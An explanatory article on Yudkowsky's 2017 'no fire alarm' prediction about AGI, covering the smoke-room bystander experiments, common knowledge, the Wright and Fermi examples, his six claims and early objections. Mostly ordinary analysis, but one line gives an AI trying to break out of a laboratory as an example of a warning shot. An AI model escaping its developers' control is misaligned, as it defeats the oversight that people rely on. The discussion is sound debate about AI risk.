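# The 2017 "No Fire Alarm" Prediction for Artificial General Intelligence and the Expert Warnings of 2023

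## AGI, takeoff speed and the 1968 smoke experiment

The "no fire alarm" prediction, published in October 2017 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher, is that no event before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) will make everyone agree that it is near. There will therefore be no moment when people all know that they can act on the danger without looking foolish. In 2023 thousands of people, including well-known AI scientists, signed a public letter asking for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Scientists and company heads then signed a shorter statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and governments held summits and founded institutes to study the danger. People who follow the field still disagree about whether these events refute the prediction.

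AGI means AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, unlike a program that only plays chess or reads X-rays. Researchers have no agreed test for it, so two experts can disagree about whether the same system qualifies. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field, including AI development.

"Takeoff" is the usual word for AI's passage from modest to overwhelming ability. In a fast takeoff, this takes days to months. The standard argument for a fast takeoff is a feedback loop in which an AI that is good at AI research designs a better AI researcher, which designs a better one again, with each round taking less time. In a gradual takeoff, AI visibly transforms the world over years before it becomes overwhelmingly capable. The difference matters for warnings because a fast takeoff might leave very little to see before the most dangerous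 point.

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that works on the safety of advanced AI. He argued for fast takeoff long before 2017, notably in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. But his prediction also relies on a claim about how people behave in groups, which he took from a 1960s psychology experiment. That claim could be true whether takeoff is fast or slow.

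### The smoke-filled room

In 1964 a newspaper wrongly reported that 38 people had seen or heard the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York and had done nothing. Two social psychologists, Bibb Latané and John Darley, began a series of experiments on why witnesses in groups fail to act. *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Latané and Darley, 1968) describes one in which male students at Columbia University came in for what they thought was an interview about city life. The students filled in a questionnaire in a small waiting room. After a few minutes the experimenters began to pipe smoke through a wall vent and watched through a one-way window. They stopped when somebody came out to report the smoke, or six minutes after the student had first noticed it, when the haze made it hard to see across the room.

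Of the 24 students who waited alone, 18 (75 percent) reported the smoke, and half of the 24 did so within two minutes of noticing it. Ten others each sat with two actors instructed to glance at the smoke, shrug and go on writing. One of the ten reported it. The other nine coughed, rubbed their eyes and fanned the fumes from their faces, but stayed in the room and kept working on the questionnaire.

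The remaining 24 students sat in eight groups of three, with no actors. Somebody reported the smoke in three of the eight groups (38 percent). Students alone had stayed silent 25 percent of the time, so if each group member had behaved the same way, about 98 percent of the groups would have reported it (1 − 0.25³). Only one of the 24 students reported the smoke within the first four minutes. Students with others in the room also took longer to notice it, typically about 20 seconds, while most lone students saw it within five, perhaps because people avoid looking around when they are among strangers.

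Afterwards the experimenters asked the students about the smoke. Those who had reported it were mostly unsure that it was dangerous but thought it odd enough to mention. Those who had not reported it were just as unsure what it was, but had decided it was not a fire. They suggested steam, vapour from the air conditioning, or smog that the experimenters had added to imitate a city. Two suggested a "truth gas" meant to make them answer the questionnaire honestly. Almost all of them denied that the other people in the room had affected them.

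The students may have hidden their fear to avoid looking panicky, or they may have seen calm faces and honestly concluded that there was nothing to fear. Both explanations are consistent with the interviews. Yudkowsky stresses embarrassment, but Katja Grace (2021), a researcher at the forecasting group AI Impacts, points out that Latané and Darley themselves leaned towards the honest misreading. The students' explanation that the smoke was steam fits that view, but they could not tell that their neighbours had influenced them, so their accounts of their own motives are unreliable. The distinction affects what would help, since better evidence could correct a misreading of the danger, but people who are only embarrassed need permission to move.

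### Replications, and groups that do respond

The 1968 experiment was small, with ten students tested alongside actors and eight groups of three, so later research counts for more than its figures. The closest follow-up, Kinateder and Warren's *Social Influence on Evacuation Behavior in Real and Virtual Environments* (2016), used a ringing fire alarm instead of smoke. It tested 150 people at Brown University, half in a real laboratory and half in a virtual copy of it. Each person did a dull picture-matching task alone, beside an actor who ignored the alarm, or beside an actor who walked out. Across both settings, 26 of 50 people left when alone, 9 of 50 left when the actor stayed, and 38 of 50 left when the actor walked out. The effect was stronger in the real room, where the published odds imply that 17 of 25 left when alone, 3 of 25 when the actor stayed, and 23 of 25 when the actor walked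 out.

Company can therefore keep people in place or prompt them to leave, since one person who gets up makes others more likely to follow. Kinateder and Warren also asked people how much risk they had felt. The ratings did not differ reliably between the three conditions and did not help predict who left. This fits embarrassment better than honest misreading, although people gave their ratings after the event and the difference between conditions came fairly close to statistical significance. *Risk perception in fire evacuation behavior revisited* (Kinateder, Kuligowski and colleagues, 2015), a review of fire research, allows for both explanations. Other people's passivity may lower the risk a person perceives, or it may lead that person to set their own judgement aside.

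Bystander research more broadly deals with people who need help, and there the effect is real but usually milder. FORRT's *Bystander Effect*, an entry in an open-science training network's catalogue, covers a 1981 review by Latané and Steve Nida in which people alone helped more often in 48 of 56 comparisons. About 75 percent of people alone helped, against fewer than 53 percent of those in company. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) pooled 105 effect sizes from more than 7,700 participants and found an average of −0.35, meaning that company lowered helping by about a third of a standard deviation. The smoke-room version with two stone-faced actors is an extreme case, since the gap there between 75 and 10 percent comes to about 1.8 standard deviations by a common conversion from odds, some five times as large.

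Fischer and colleagues also found that the effect was weaker when the situation seemed dangerous, when an attacker was present, when the bystanders knew one another, and when they were ordinary people instead of actors told to do nothing. Their explanation is that people recognise a dangerous emergency faster and with less doubt. An earlier experiment by Fischer, Greitemeyer and colleagues, *The unresponsive bystander* (2006), similarly found that when the danger was high, people helped about as often with another bystander present as they did alone.

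The most encouraging evidence comes from street cameras. Years before the 2017 essay, in *Bystander Apathy*, Yudkowsky had summarised the research as showing that larger groups are less likely to act even collectively. That was true of the smoke room, but it does not hold for public fights and quarrels. *Would I be helped?* (Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, 2019) examined security footage of such conflicts in the Netherlands, South Africa and the United Kingdom. As Discover Society's *The Helpful Bystander* (2019) reports, at least one bystander stepped in in nine out of ten cases, and typically three or four did. Somebody was also more likely to intervene when more bystanders were present, so a victim can be better off in a crowd even if each person is a little less likely to help.

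Smoke from a vent is more ambiguous than a fistfight, and even a siren may not make the situation clear. In the road-tunnel experiment in *Pedestrian behavior during evacuation from road tunnel in smoke condition*, volunteers who knew they had signed up for an evacuation experiment sat in a bus while artificial smoke gathered around it. They talked about the smoke but stayed seated. Thirteen seconds in, a siren started, and they grew alarmed but still didn't get up. The first nine got up at 27 seconds, after a recorded voice had begun telling them to leave their vehicle and walk to the nearest exit.

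### Pluralistic ignorance and common knowledge

Psychologists call the effect in the waiting room pluralistic ignorance. People hide their own worry, take the calm of others as real, and so misjudge what the group believes. A worried student composes his face before he looks up to see how the others are reacting. They see him looking calm and become a little less worried, or at least less willing to show it, which he takes as confirmation. This can happen without anyone lying or learning anything new about the smoke. It can also happen to a whole country. *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* (De Freitas, Huang and Pinker, 2026) gives the example of a regime that everyone assumes everyone else supports, when in fact no one does.

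How the trap can be broken depends on what people know about each other's knowledge. Knowledge is private when each person knows something but does not know that the others know it. De Freitas and colleagues give the example of apartment residents who all watch an act of vandalism through cracks in their curtains. Knowledge is shared when each person also knows that the others know, but this awareness extends only a level or two. It is common knowledge when everyone knows, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on without end.

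Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe are in a waiting room with smoke coming in under the door. Each privately thinks there is a 20 percent chance of a fire. If nobody were watching, each would leave at a 1 percent chance. But in the group, each will leave only if sure that the other two won't think them foolish. All three think a person who walks out looks foolish unless that person had good reason to expect the others to understand.

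- **Private knowledge.** Ana cannot tell whether Ben and Chloe take the stuff for smoke or for steam. She cannot be sure of their good opinion, so she stays. Ben and Chloe reason in the same way, and each of the three now sees two people sitting still.
- **Shared knowledge.** A receptionist whispers to each of them, separately, that the other two are worried. Ana now knows that Ben sees the danger. She does not know that Ben has heard the same about her. For all she can tell, Ben believes that she has no idea of his worry, and then her exit would look to him like a panic she could not have expected anyone to understand. She stays. Another whisper would close this gap and leave a similar one a step further up.
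- **Common knowledge.** On another day there is no smoke, but a loud bell rings. All three hear it and see one another hear it, and everybody in the building learned long ago that people walk out when it rings. Ana knows that Ben knows that she knows, as far up as anyone cares to go. They all leave, although 99 times out of 100 the bell means nothing.

A group needs more common knowledge when its members judge each other more harshly. If the three had excused anyone who had a good reason to be afraid, the first whisper would have been enough.

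The same point fits in one line of arithmetic. Let *p* be the chance of a fire, *L* the loss from staying in one, *c* the trouble of leaving, *q* the chance that the others will think Ana foolish, and *S* how much that would hurt. She leaves when

*pL* > *c* + *qS*.

In this example, *L* is 1,000, *c* is 1 and *S* is 300. With the smoke, *p* is 0.2 and *q* is assumed to be 0.8. Leaving spares her an expected loss of 200 but exposes her to one of 241, so she stays seated. With the bell, *p* is only 0.01 but *q* is zero. Leaving now spares her 10 and loses her 1, so she leaves even though a fire is twenty times less likely, because the bell changed *q*. The rule "only if sure" is the limiting case in which *S* is so large that any doubt keeps her seated. With *S* at 300, smoke that raised *p* to 0.25 would make her leave without a bell, which agrees with the finding that groups do respond once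 a danger is plain enough.

People seem to treat public signals differently from private ones. In *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge*, Thomas et al. (2014) offered participants a gamble that paid off only if a partner also took it. More of them took it when both partners had heard the terms over a loudspeaker than when a messenger had told both, or when each had learned them separately.

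People apparently infer every layer of common knowledge at once from an openly witnessed event, since nobody works through an endless chain of "she knows that he knows". De Freitas and colleagues described small incidents to 60 people, such as a car crash in front of two neighbours, and asked what one neighbour could be certain of. When the neighbours had watched the crash together, the average rating was 88 out of 100 for the crash itself and 73 for a belief with six layers of knowing about knowing. In a second study, which used cartoons, 89.5 percent accepted a belief 18 layers deep when the characters had seen a coffee spill in plain sight of each other, but only 17.5 percent did when each had watched from hiding. The second figure should have been zero, so some people also assume common knowledge where none exists.

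A fire alarm does not always reduce *q* to zero, either. The alarm in the Brown experiment was loud and public, but in the real room 22 of the 25 people with a passive companion stayed. A neighbour who hears the alarm and carries on working is also public evidence, and it counts against leaving. People later disputed how far real fire alarms work in the way Yudkowsky supposes.

Common knowledge can also make people less likely to act when one volunteer is enough for everybody. In *Recursive mentalizing and common knowledge in the bystander effect*, Thomas, De Freitas and colleagues (2016) studied cases where each person would rather someone else helped. People held back when they thought others would feel obliged to step in, and the ordinary bystander effect appeared when everyone knew that everyone knew help was needed. Latané and Darley measured whether people reported smoke, which one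 person can do for everyone, unlike leaving a burning building.

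## October 2017: the argument that no agreed sign would come

MIRI published Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* on 13 October 2017. Yudkowsky was replying to people who thought AGI was too distant for anyone to do useful safety work yet. He noticed that they rarely said when the work should begin. He thought that in practice they were waiting for some unspecified event that would make it clear to everyone that AGI was near, and he argued that no such event would come.

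### Evidence and permission

People leave when a fire alarm sounds but hesitate when they see smoke, even though smoke is better evidence of fire. Yudkowsky concluded from this that people misunderstand why they hesitate. In his view, they think they doubt there is a fire, but they are really afraid that the others see it differently.

He thought people made the same mistake about AGI, and he offered a test for it. Someone who gives AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving within some number of years, but feels too uncertain to act, imagines that everyone on Earth gives the same odds and agrees on what to do at those odds. If acting then feels much easier, the hesitation was not about the date. The test isn't perfect, because universal agreement would be some evidence that the estimate was right, and a careful person could reasonably feel surer for that reason alone.

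Yudkowsky also rejected the idea that a distant date justifies waiting. He borrowed an example from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. If astronomers spotted an alien spaceship due to land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it at once, and anyone who wanted to wait would need to give a schedule of what to do and when. Yudkowsky had seen no such schedule for AGI. He also argued that if everyone agreed it was time to act, the work would no longer be neglected, so anyone who had waited until then would be too late to add much.

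### Wilbur Wright's fifty years and Enrico Fermi's ten percent

Yudkowsky argued that experts can't tell when AGI is a few years off, which weakens the case for waiting. He reasoned that even inventors have misjudged their own inventions shortly before making them work. Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in December 1903.

Wright told this story at his own expense in a 1908 speech in Paris, but accounts of the remark differ. In the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's version, Wilbur predicted that people would fly one day, though not within the brothers' lifetime. Orville remembered him saying "a thousand years". A Mississippi State University page on the 1901 glider suggests that the remark has been exaggerated in the retelling.

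Wilbur Wright also made this remark at a low point. According to NASA's chronology *Wilbur & Orville Wright* (2023), the brothers left their camp at Kitty Hawk on 20 August 1901, pessimistic after a summer of gliding. On 18 September Wilbur told engineers in Chicago that the published figures for air pressure on curved wings appeared to be wrong. Between October and December the brothers made their own measurements in a wind tunnel and produced the first tables from which anyone could design an aeroplane that would fly. They built a glider from these figures, made between 700 and 1,000 glides with it in the autumn of 1902, and began planning a powered machine that December. So Wilbur was badly wrong two years before the first powered flight, but a year before it he had a good idea of what remained to be done. This is consistent with Yudkowsky's view that confident predictions are rarely possible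 more than a year or two ahead.

Outsiders took much longer to recognize the achievement. A few newspapers printed inaccurate accounts the day after the flight, and within two weeks a Boston businessman had written to a senator about using the invention in war, but most of the press ignored the flight. Kelly (1955), in *They Wouldn't Believe*, attributed this to disbelief. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the world understood what the Wrights had done only in 1909, when Wilbur flew over Manhattan. Yudkowsky predicted that nothing short of a running AGI would serve as an alarm, but in the case of flight, even a working machine did not serve as one for nearly six years.

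His other case is Enrico Fermi, the Italian physicist who built the first nuclear reactor. Yudkowsky writes that in 1939, three years before that reactor ran, Fermi was 90 percent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction. In such a reaction, each atom that splits releases neutrons that split others. The figure comes from Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had thought of nuclear chain reactions in 1933. In his *Reminiscences* in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled asking a colleague, Isidor Rabi, to tell Fermi that research on uranium should stay secret because it might lead to bombs. Fermi answered "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi asked what he meant, he said that a chain reaction was a remote possibility, perhaps 10 percent. Rabi replied that 10 percent is not remote if it means that we may die of it.

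*Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) dates this exchange to about 1 February 1939. Fermi and Niels Bohr had told American physicists about the discovery of fission less than a week earlier, and nobody had yet checked whether splitting uranium released any neutrons. On 3 March, Szilard and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons in an afternoon's experiment. Fermi then detected them in his own experiment and was soon explaining the possibilities to the US Navy. His estimate of ten percent was defensible in the first week, and he reconsidered it when he had a measurement.

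Fermi doubted for longer that anyone could build a bomb, until 1941 according to Byers (2002) in *Fermi and Szilard*. Mark Oliphant, a physicist visiting from Britain that spring, found him interested only in whether a reactor would work. Yudkowsky also believed that Fermi had said in 1940 that useful power from fission was fifty years off, if it was possible at all, but admitted he had not kept the citation.

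Badash and colleagues found a headline from April 1939 about physicists debating whether their experiments would blow up two miles of landscape, and they concluded that anyone who could read could have known an atomic bomb was conceivable. But most physicists thought building one was a task for the next generation. It would need uranium-235, a rare form of uranium, and Bohr thought that separating enough of it would take the efforts of an entire country. In Yudkowsky's terms, the public signs that a bomb was possible were smoke, which anyone could see, but experts still disagreed about how much time was left.

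Two cases picked because the experts were wrong cannot show how often experts are wrong. Yudkowsky conceded that people had also said "fifty years" when the invention really was fifty years away. He argued that someone who can't yet see how to do a thing feels the same whether it is near or fifty years away. Similarly, a person rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1 needs twenty rolls on average, and because each roll is independent, the expected wait is still twenty after any number of failures. Even a perfectly rational player expects to need twenty more rolls just before the winning one. Invention resembles this game when it depends on an insight that nobody has had, but less so once people know the remaining steps, as the Wrights did by the end of 1902.

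### Peak knowledge and better tools

Wright and Fermi were at least among the people who knew most. An invention arrives when the best-informed group can make it work, but other people tend to judge how far off it is by what they know themselves. Yudkowsky supposed that when Fermi's reactor started up at the University of Chicago, most physicists outside the project still thought such a thing was decades away. He gave no evidence of what they thought, and wartime secrecy would explain much of their ignorance. Still, if an average AI researcher can't see how to build AGI, that is only weak evidence that the leading laboratory can't either.

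Yudkowsky also argued that AGI forecasts should account for improving tools. He asked people on Twitter how many years back they would have to go before one graduate student in 2017 could do, in a week, anything the whole research community could do with neural networks at that earlier time. The most common answer was five years, which matched his own impression, though the poll was informal and he didn't know the respondents' credentials. Researchers who called AGI decades away often stressed how many months of painful adjustment their systems needed. He thought they were estimating how long AGI would take with 2017 tools, and that their work would always feel hard because leading researchers are paid to do what a student can't do in a week.

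He compared them to Ernest Rutherford, the foremost nuclear physicist of his time, who in 1933 called the idea of getting useful energy from atoms "moonshine". The full sentence, which Badash and colleagues quote, covers only the means and knowledge available at the time. With that limit it was true, because nobody discovered fission until the end of 1938. But Rutherford also believed that atomic nuclei would go on absorbing more energy than they gave back. He dismissed a scheme for a chain reaction that Szilard brought to him, though that particular scheme was impractical. Even the optimists of the day expected only better versions of known reactions, not a new kind.

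This argument weakens the case for confidence that AGI is far away, but it does not support the claim that AGI is close. Yudkowsky said repeatedly that he could not predict the timing either.

### A question from the audience

At a conference, Yudkowsky heard a panel of well-known AI researchers agree that AGI was very far off, though two famous panelists kept quiet. He asked the panel to name "the least impressive accomplishment" that they were very confident nobody could manage in the next two years.

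After a silence, two panellists answered, more tentatively than they had spoken before. One named a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other named Winograd schemas, puzzles that require common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. Programs were then getting 50 to 60 percent of these right, and the panellist felt sure that none would reach 80 or 90 percent within two years. A paper submitted at most 44 days after the conference reported scores of up to 70 percent. With a year left, the forecast still held when Yudkowsky wrote, and he credited the panellist for leaving a margin of error.

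He was more interested in the panellists' silence. If they had a model of progress good enough to rule out AGI for decades, he reasoned, they should have had easier predictions ready about the next two years. He concluded that they had no model at all and that they began to build one only when he asked for a specific prediction.

Yudkowsky told the story without naming the conference or the speakers, and there are other explanations for the silence. Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind, was present, and Yudkowsky joked that if anyone named something too easy, DeepMind would do it. The question was also hard because asking for the least impressive impossible feat tested the limits of what the panel knew. A researcher can be sure that AI will not master every human skill within two years and still be unwilling to bet against any one modest feat.

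He found more support in a 2017 survey by Grace and colleagues of 352 machine-learning researchers. One group estimated an even chance that unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 44 years. Another group estimated an even chance that machines could fully automate all occupations within 121 years, although the two questions sound nearly the same. The second group had first given dates for individual occupations, which may have pushed its final answer later. Even so, the 77-year gap suggests that few of the researchers had a settled view.

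### Deep Blue, AlphaGo and the three conditions

Yudkowsky argued that even real progress in AI would not serve as an agreed sign, because a sceptic can always explain a success away, often with good reason. Nobody knows in advance how much intelligence a task requires or how easily a program can avoid needing it. The first impressive tasks that machines manage will therefore tend to be the ones whose difficulty people had most overestimated. Some people once thought that a computer would need something close to general intelligence to win the world chess championship. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 with methods that were of little use for anything but chess, and observers learned more about chess than about AGI.

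The effect is easy to put in numbers. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that someone will develop general methods, good enough for almost any task, within ten years. Suppose also that people are 80 percent sure that a certain game requires such methods. The other 20 percent is for a shortcut, which programmers would have an even chance of finding in that time. The chance that a machine wins the game within ten years is then

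0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.145.

If a machine does win, the chance that general methods have arrived rises from 5 percent to about 34 percent (0.05 ÷ 0.145), while confidence that the game required them falls from 80 percent to about 28 percent (0.8 × 0.05 ÷ 0.145). The victory is therefore evidence both of progress and that the game was easy. An observer who had thought a shortcut 60 percent likely would reason just as correctly from the same victory but put the chance of general methods at only 15 percent.

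AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, impressed Yudkowsky because its methods looked fairly general. He concluded that existing techniques would go further than he had expected. But he could not say whether a computer champion at Go comes ten years before AGI, because finding out would require watching a thousand planets like Earth develop AI and comparing the dates.

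He then listed three conditions under which, judging by their own articles, leading scientists would believe that AGI was imminent:

- They can personally see how to build it with their current tools.
- Their own work no longer feels difficult.
- Their AI impresses them with its intelligence in ways that still seem magical to them, and not only in the parts that they know how to engineer.

He argued that all three would come too late. Researchers can see how to build AGI only when the last piece is almost in place. The second condition never holds at the frontier, where the work is difficult by definition. As for the third, an AI that seems thoroughly intelligent even to its makers is probably already an AGI.

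Yudkowsky inferred these conditions from the reasons that laboratory heads and others typically gave for thinking AGI was distant. The scientists had not announced the conditions themselves, and he did not cite the articles. Someone who gives "I don't know how to build it" as a reason for doubt might still be persuaded by other evidence, so the list is best read as a prediction about what stubborn experts will keep saying.

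### The law of continued failure and the Einstein letter

Even a clear sign would not have reassured Yudkowsky much, because he doubted that institutions would use it well. He proposed a "law of continued failure", under which a system that fails massively and obviously will not begin to work properly after the next shock. He argued that a country careless enough to protect bank accounts and credit applications with a nine-digit number, apparently an allusion to US Social Security numbers, would not improve after a hundred million of the numbers leaked. Likewise, he expected authorities who changed the subject from human extinction to the security of self-driving cars to be no wiser later.

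He had seen something similar among MIRI's donors. People who gave one year usually gave the next, but a year later, those who had planned to give "next year" were often still planning to. There were exceptions, such as students who waited until they had jobs and then gave.

The history of the atomic bomb includes a harder test of the argument, which Yudkowsky left out. In July 1939 Szilard worked out that uranium and graphite together might sustain a chain reaction, and began to worry that Germany would get there first. He drafted a letter to President Roosevelt, which Albert Einstein signed. The letter, dated 2 August, warned of "extremely powerful bombs". Alexander Sachs, an economist who knew Roosevelt, did not deliver it until 11 October. According to OSTI's *Einstein's Letter (1939)*, a US Department of Energy history, Roosevelt was noncommittal at first and worried about the money,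 but changed his mind over breakfast the next day.

Roosevelt set up a committee, which met on 21 October. Szilard recalled the army's representative telling the scientists that it usually took two wars to find out whether a new weapon was any good, and that morale won wars anyway. Eugene Wigner, another Hungarian physicist, politely asked whether the army then needed such a large budget. The scientists left with a promise of $6,000 for graphite, and the money arrived the following spring. Szilard wrote that from the end of June 1939 until that spring, nobody in the United States ran an experiment aimed at a chain reaction in natural uranium. In June 1940 the committee's chairman dissolved an advisory group on the day it met, because Fermi, Szilard and Wigner were foreigners or recent citizens. Szilard recalled that work then stood still for another six months. He was impatient and had a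 grievance, but the Nuclear Museum in New Mexico also describes the committee as poorly funded.

The American government, which had promised $6,000 in 1939, eventually spent two billion dollars on the bomb. In the spring of 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, calculated that a bomb would need a few kilograms of uranium-235, not tons. Oliphant came back to America in the autumn of 1941 to press the point. According to the Nuclear Museum, a new committee marked the official shift from research to development that year. The museum also calls Einstein's letter vital.

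This is a serious exception to the law of continued failure. The American government handled the first warning badly, but within a few years a more precise calculation and the pressure of war helped it run an enormous and effective programme. Its aim was to build the weapon before a rival could, so the case is less encouraging for anyone who hopes a warning will make governments hold a technology back. Fear of rivals also led other governments to act before physicists agreed, and faster than Roosevelt's government responded to Einstein. On 22 April 1939 a French team reported that each uranium atom releases several neutrons when it splits. Badash and colleagues found that four days later a British minister was asking for help to secure Belgian uranium, and that German officials held a conference on the subject on 29 April.

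Szilard tried to hold back the knowledge but failed at first. Fermi won the argument over secrecy in 1939, although *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, If Anyone Builds It's online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes Fermi as losing it. Once the French had published their first results on neutrons, Fermi insisted on publishing too, and both Columbia papers on neutrons came out that April. Szilard got his way only in the spring of 1940.

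### The six claims

Six of Yudkowsky's forecasts are definite enough to check against events.

1. Nothing short of a running AGI will convince everybody that AGI is near. There will be "no unmistakable sign before then that everyone knows and agrees on".
2. It will never be common knowledge that people can call AGI imminent and act on it "without fear of looking stupid or frightened".
3. Experts will disagree to the end. Even in the last years or months, some will object that they still don't know how to build AGI, and prestigious heads of research groups "will still be writing articles" against the folly of worrying about catastrophe.
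4. Any general panic will be "based on terrible reasoning", will match the real timeline only by coincidence, and will centre on relatively trivial dangers. Yudkowsky imagined a Hollywood film setting it off.
5. After each breakthrough, researchers still won't know how many more AGI requires, so "timelines will continue to be similarly murky".
6. Institutions that failed to respond early will not respond competently later. There is "no sign and portent, no threshold crossed" that suddenly makes people do things right.

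He held the six claims with varying confidence. He wrote "So there isn't going to be a fire alarm. Period" without qualification, but introduced the fifth claim with "so far as I can presently estimate". MIRI chose that passage for its newsletter, including the forecast that people would probably "occupy our present epistemic state until very near the end".

He also described a possible partial exception. A flood of papers might report solutions to frightening problems at a growing pace, until even people who considered themselves sober suggested that AGI was perhaps fifteen years away. Very close to the end, the signs might become so blatant that people could say "ten years" without embarrassment. He called this scenario implausibly specific. He also thought more respected figures might speak up, as Russell had, and as Elon Musk had when he tweeted about *Superintelligence*, a book by the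 philosopher Nick Bostrom. More warnings from respected people would therefore not, by themselves, contradict his argument.

He saw a significant chance that AGI would come from a secret project that showed outsiders little until it succeeded, like the Manhattan Project before Hiroshima. The first two claims could then come true because nobody outside had seen anything, even if embarrassment and pluralistic ignorance played no part.

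The word "everyone" also makes the first claim harder to refute. If it means literally every person, a single prominent dissenter is enough to keep the claim true, and people almost never all agree on anything. A real fire alarm doesn't require unanimity, because people can walk out without looking foolish even if others in the building are sure that it is a drill. The second claim is closer to what happens in a burning building, and it is easier to refute.

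### Three readings of "fire alarm"

People arguing about the essay have used "fire alarm" in at least three senses. One is an event that experts agree means AGI is near. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*, a question-and-answer page on AI safety, uses this sense. Its example is an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, provided people widely agree that general human-level reasoning will soon follow. The page distinguishes a fire alarm from a warning shot, such as an AI trying to break out of a laboratory.

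"Fire alarm" can mean anything that makes it respectable to worry (the permission reading), which is closest to the example of smoke in a waiting room. It can also mean a signal that makes people act (the action reading), as a real alarm makes people leave a building.

Agreement that AGI is dangerous, agreement that it is near, and action can each occur without the others. Scientists and company heads could declare AGI dangerous without agreeing on when it will come or changing what they do. Everyone could agree that AGI is near and welcome it. Governments can act on a disputed sign, as the British and Germans did in April 1939.

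| Claim | Reading it rests on | What people can judge before AGI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No agreed sign | Sign | An agreed sign would refute it, but the lack of one so far cannot confirm it |
| 2. No common knowledge that acting is safe | Permission | Whether people still pay a social price for acting on the danger |
| 3. Disagreement to the end | Sign | Whether prominent experts still disagree, though not whether they will at the end |
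| 4. Badly reasoned panic | Permission for the worry, sign for its timing | The quality of the reasoning, but not yet its match with the real date |
| 5. Murky timelines | Sign | Whether forecasts converge after a breakthrough, but not whether they converge on the right date |
| 6. Continued failure | Action | What institutions have done so far |

The limits in the last column come from how Yudkowsky framed his prediction. He wrote that no accepted sign would appear 10, 5 or 2 years before AGI, and nobody can date those years without knowing when AGI will arrive. If it arrives in 2030, the ten-year period began in 2020, the five-year period began in 2025, and the two-year period begins in 2028. If it arrives in 2045, the earliest period begins in 2035, so nothing said or signed in 2023 falls inside any of them.

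Suppose everyone agreed next year that AGI was two years away, but it then took another thirty. Yudkowsky would have been wrong that people would never agree on a sign, but right that a general panic would be unrelated to the real timeline.

Even the arrival of AGI may not settle the matter, since researchers have no agreed test for it. People who think it has already arrived can judge all six claims today, while those who think it is decades away will say that most of the evidence is not yet available.

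## 2017 to 2022: objections, proposed warning signs and the takeoff debate

Most of the early replies to the essay disputed its tone and implied timeline. Two days after Yudkowsky published it, a MetaFilter user objected that AI had the opposite record to flight and fission, since people had been calling it ten years away for longer than the user had been alive. This is a fair objection to using Wright and Fermi as examples, but it doesn't support waiting for an agreed sign, because people are slower to believe a real warning from a field known for false alarms.

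Sarah, a commenter on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place, gave a fuller reply. She worked on applications of AI and expected AGI later than Yudkowsky seemed to. Performance on the benchmarks she followed had risen only in step with computing power. Programs were very poor at applying what they had learned on one problem to another, and she thought AGI would take theoretical breakthroughs nobody had made yet. She also doubted that a secret laboratory was far ahead. New papers disappointed her about as often as they impressed her, which she would not have expected if the best work were hidden, unless the people hiding it were unusually cunning.

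When people pressed Sarah for dates, she gave guesses that she admitted were contradictory. Her only firm prediction was that AGI would not arrive within five to ten years using ideas already published in 2017. The ten years end in October 2027. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was published in June 2017, so her prediction is less safe than it must have seemed to her.

None of this contradicted the main prediction. When another commenter asked what she disagreed with, she said she guessed she didn't disagree about the fire alarm. Someone else wondered whether a conceptual breakthrough would be her own alarm, but had heard few others name it as a sign. Perhaps it would be, but a person can't tell from a private alarm what other people will think of her.

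A later post, *AI Fire Alarm Scenarios*, made the idea easier to test by defining an alarm by its effect on 90 percent of AI researchers, so a few unconvinced researchers would not stop an event from counting. The author declined to defend the post's odds, which were guesses and included a 15 percent chance of an alarm that none of the listed scenarios covered.

### How people treat real fire alarms

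In September 2021, Grace criticized the fire alarm metaphor itself. She argued that people seldom escape dangers, including fires, through the kind of alarm Yudkowsky describes, so the lack of one for AGI matters less than he thinks. She neither expected an alarm for AGI nor ruled one out.

Grace began with a filmed rerun of the smoke-room experiment in which a smoke alarm also went off. A person alone jumped up to investigate, while people sitting with passive actors stayed put through the smoke and noise. The psychologist in the film, Dominic Abrams, told her that the participants were real but that his team never wrote up the study. In another film, people who heard a fire alarm waited until a person in a vest told them what to do, then moved quickly. She also described the 1979 fire at a Woolworths store in Manchester, which killed ten people, all in the restaurant. According to the evacuation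 expert Ed Galea, diners who could see smoke and hear the alarms felt they had time to finish meals they had paid for. Grace was careful about this case because the alarm may have sounded too late to help.

Some of her evidence is thin, such as a month's worth of tweets from people ignoring alarms. A LessWrong reader pointed out that several of them may have been ignoring drills. But in the published experiment at Brown University, most people with a passive companion sat through a ringing alarm, which supports her main point.

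Fire alarms do sometimes get people out of buildings, and Grace considered how. She had the most trouble with Yudkowsky's explanation, that they create common knowledge. She argued that an alarm can't create common knowledge of a fire, because there usually isn't one. It might create common knowledge of a small risk, such as 1 percent, but people don't know what risk a ringing alarm indicates, so they can hardly share a figure. It also can't easily create common knowledge that leaving isn't embarrassing, because everyone has seen people ignore alarms and can't be certain how others will react to one.

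That last argument defeats the strict version of the theory but not a looser one, in which an alarm only has to make *q*, the chance of looking foolish, small enough that *pL* > *c* + *qS*, even if *q* stays above zero.

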